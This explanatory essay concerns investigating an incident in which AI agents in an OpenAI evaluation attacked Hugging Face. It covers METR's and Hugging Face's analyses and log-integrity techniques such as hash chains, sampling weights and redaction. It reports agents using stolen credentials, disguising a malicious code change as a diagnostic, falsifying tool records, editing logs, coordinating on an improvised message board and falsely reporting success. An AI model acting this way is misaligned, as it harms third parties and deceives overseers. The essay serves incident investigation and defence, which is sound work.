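Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made some ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

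More seriously, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the analysis was, above all, "very credulous".

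GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though it was the less active of the two models. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. Researchers would normally use human labels to estimate such a judge's errors. Here, labeling would have been expensive because people needed a lot of context to understand a passage and the agents had developed their own jargon.

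These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The count of messages on the board relies mostly on fixed text patterns. The figure of about 700 attackers relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, and the accounts of what agents intended depend on that classification even more.

### The terms of access

OpenAI decided which records the investigators saw, and let them study the logs only at its offices. The agreed period for the records ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, before that period began, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after it ended. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts".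 He thinks the break-in at OpenAI matters more for judging how severe the incident was.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, countered in the same article that outside experts get access to nuclear and aviation systems, even though the makers of those systems also have secrets to protect. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the researchers but said the report was not truly independent because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

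METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. The terms weaken those conclusions less than they weaken any claim about the incident as a whole, because a complete set of transcripts from one week can't show what agents did in the other nine or ten weeks.

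### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

Hugging Face began its own investigation before anyone knew where the agents came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, which refused because it was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The analysis therefore did not share GPT-5.6 Sol's particular biases, though GLM-5.2 may have had others.

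*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, more detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Only part of the timeline is an independent record. Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs recovered from an outside computer the agents were using as a base, then matched them with logs from its own platform. The agents had full control of the outside computer, so the platform logs are better evidence, although the agents took over parts of the platform too.

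OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, which neither could have done from its own logs alone. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the agents' storage account in its own investigation.

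Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face had mostly records of actions, and a search through private datasets fits either explanation. METR's conclusion is better supported because METR could read the agents' reasoning and messages, though it often relied on a credulous analyst to do so.

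### Estimating how many records are missing

Two logs of the same events also make it possible to estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose the refund company's scaffold logs 900 tool calls in a day, its gateway logs 800, and 760 are in both. Together the logs contain 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different calls.

The gateway caught 760 of the 900 calls in the scaffold's log, or 84.4%. If it caught the same share of all calls, its 800 records imply a total of

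N = (900 × 800) / 760 ≈ 947

so about seven calls are in neither log. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. METR's test with 100 messages is a one-way version of it, with the board as one catch and the transcripts as the other.

The method assumes, often wrongly, that a call missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. If a script made another 100 calls that passed through neither the scaffold's wrapper nor the gateway, the true total would be above 1,000, but the estimate would still be 947. When both logs may miss the same calls, the estimate is safer to read as a minimum. Logs from different layers, such as a scaffold and a payment provider, are less likely to miss the same calls.

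Bad matching has the opposite effect. If 20 of the shared calls had lost their identifiers, only 740 would match, and the estimate would rise to 973 even though the actual number of calls had not changed.

### Hash chains, append-only storage and custody

An estimate of missing records doesn't show whether someone has changed the ones that remain. A hash chain can. For each record r_t, the logging software computes

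h_t = H(h_(t−1), r_t)

where H is a hash function and h_(t−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. Each hash thus depends on all the records before it. If someone later changes the timeout at step 3 of the refund run to a success, the hash for that record no longer fits, and neither does any later one.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around a hash chain by recomputing every hash. They can also cut off the last few records, since a shorter chain is still valid. The software should send the latest hash to a separate place at regular intervals. If it does so every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records without leaving a mismatch.

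A hash chain reveals a change but doesn't restore the original text. Append-only storage helps preserve the original because new records can be added, but no account can alter or delete existing ones for a set period. The storage also has to be managed under accounts whose passwords no agent can obtain. The scaffold needs permission only to add records.

In the incident at OpenAI, agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate mechanism had produced them. The message board, however, was stored in a system that the agents used every day and eventually administered.

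Custody also depends on what people do during an emergency. Responders want to wipe compromised machines quickly, which destroys any evidence that no one has copied. On 5 July, after an earlier break-in, OpenAI took the affected Artifactory system offline and preserved its storage. It also saved copies of the files that agents had left with the outside storage company before it removed them. Those files contained the credentials that linked the two investigations.

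None of this proves that an entry was true when it was written. The planner's final report, "refund of $80 issued", could be wrong even if its hash chain is intact. The falsified tool records at OpenAI were likewise already false when they entered the transcripts. To find such errors, an investigator has to compare the entry with a record from another source, such as the payment provider's ledger. A hash chain also can't reveal events that nobody logged.

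### Records discarded on purpose

Full traces are large, so many companies store only some of them. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 20 fail, and keeps a random 10%. Each failure has a 90% chance of disappearing, so the chance that none survives is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

On average two failures remain. That gives a fair but very rough estimate of the failure rate, and hardly enough material to study causes.

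The company could instead keep every failure and 10% of the successes. It would then have 20 failures and 998 successes, and anyone who simply counted them would get a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 0.2%. To correct this, each run has to count for more the less likely it was to survive. If π_i is the chance of keeping run *i*, and y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then

failure rate = Σ (y_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i) = 20 / (20 + 998 × 10) = 0.2%

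The calculation is easy as long as the log contains π_i. If the company changes its sampling rule in March and doesn't record the change, a later analyst could mistake it for a change in the agents.

Comparisons between failures and successes don't need these weights. If the payments agent's input lacked an earlier refund call in 15 of the 20 failures and in 10 of the 998 successes, both shares are fair estimates.

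Knowing which runs failed is harder. In the refund run, the planner reported success, so a rule that keeps every reported failure would treat the run as a success and discard it nine times out of ten. The false reports of completion in Li's experiment suggest that this problem is likely to be common. A better rule would use the payment ledger to identify failures. It would also keep every trace for some weeks, because customers and accountants often notice a mistake long after the run.

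A company that samples transcripts from a multi-agent system should keep or discard whole runs. If three agents' logging programs each kept a random 10% of transcripts independently, only about one run in 1,000 would have all three transcripts. The usual solution is to base the decision on the run's identifier, so that every program makes the same choice.

### Redaction and privacy

Removing private details from a log can make it useless for questions that come up later. If the company blanks out customers' names and order numbers, an analyst can no longer tell whether two $80 refunds went to the same order. Replacing each order number with a code preserves that link if the same number always gets the same code. Guessing can reveal the short number behind an ordinary hash, so the company should use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret number held by someone else.

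Codes can also hide errors. If an agent mistyped a digit in the order number for one of two refunds on the same order, the two codes would look unrelated, and only someone with the original text could spot the error.

Deletion can also break a hash chain, since the remaining text no longer produces the stored hash. To avoid this, a company can hash each field separately, together with a random number, and build the chain from those hashes. When a customer asks for deletion, the company erases the field and its random number. A reader can still verify the chain and see that something is missing, but nobody can recover the deleted text by testing guesses against its hash.

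A company can also keep the full records and restrict who reads them. METR read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, but could publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It marked its paraphrases and stated at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore know where material was left out, but they have to trust METR about what it contained.

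Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that passwords and details of unfixed flaws might have to be removed before release, and that researchers could still study the agents' behaviour without them. When the article was published, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request.

### Legal duties and standards

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same requirement for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

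None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules would cover a team of agents that screens job applicants, but probably not a refund system. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the articles would not have covered OpenAI's evaluation. For most systems, Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but does not list what they must contain. A company might comply by recording tool calls without recording each agent's input.

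ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging for AI systems, could supply that list. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, in which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. The wording can still change before publication, and an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

### What an incident investigation needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work backwards from the possible causes of an incident. A cause may lie in the system itself, such as its training data, or in the circumstances, such as a malicious instruction on a web page. It may also be what they call cognitive, for instance when an agent misunderstands a request. To tell these apart, they argue, investigators need three kinds of information:

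| Information | What METR had | What the refund company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The board and about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps | The messages, inputs and tool calls of all three agents |
| System documentation and access | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, but no access to the main model | The agents' instructions, the rule for shortening their inputs, and a way to replay step 5 |
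| Information about tools | OpenAI's explanations, but no direct access to its infrastructure | How the refund tool handles timeouts and repeated requests |

Public incident reports rarely include the most useful records, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history, because they are sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

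OpenAI's experience supports the idea of a systematic list. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents set up the board they used against Hugging Face, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier improvised message board in the same benchmark. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When a second alert followed on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents' messages mattered.
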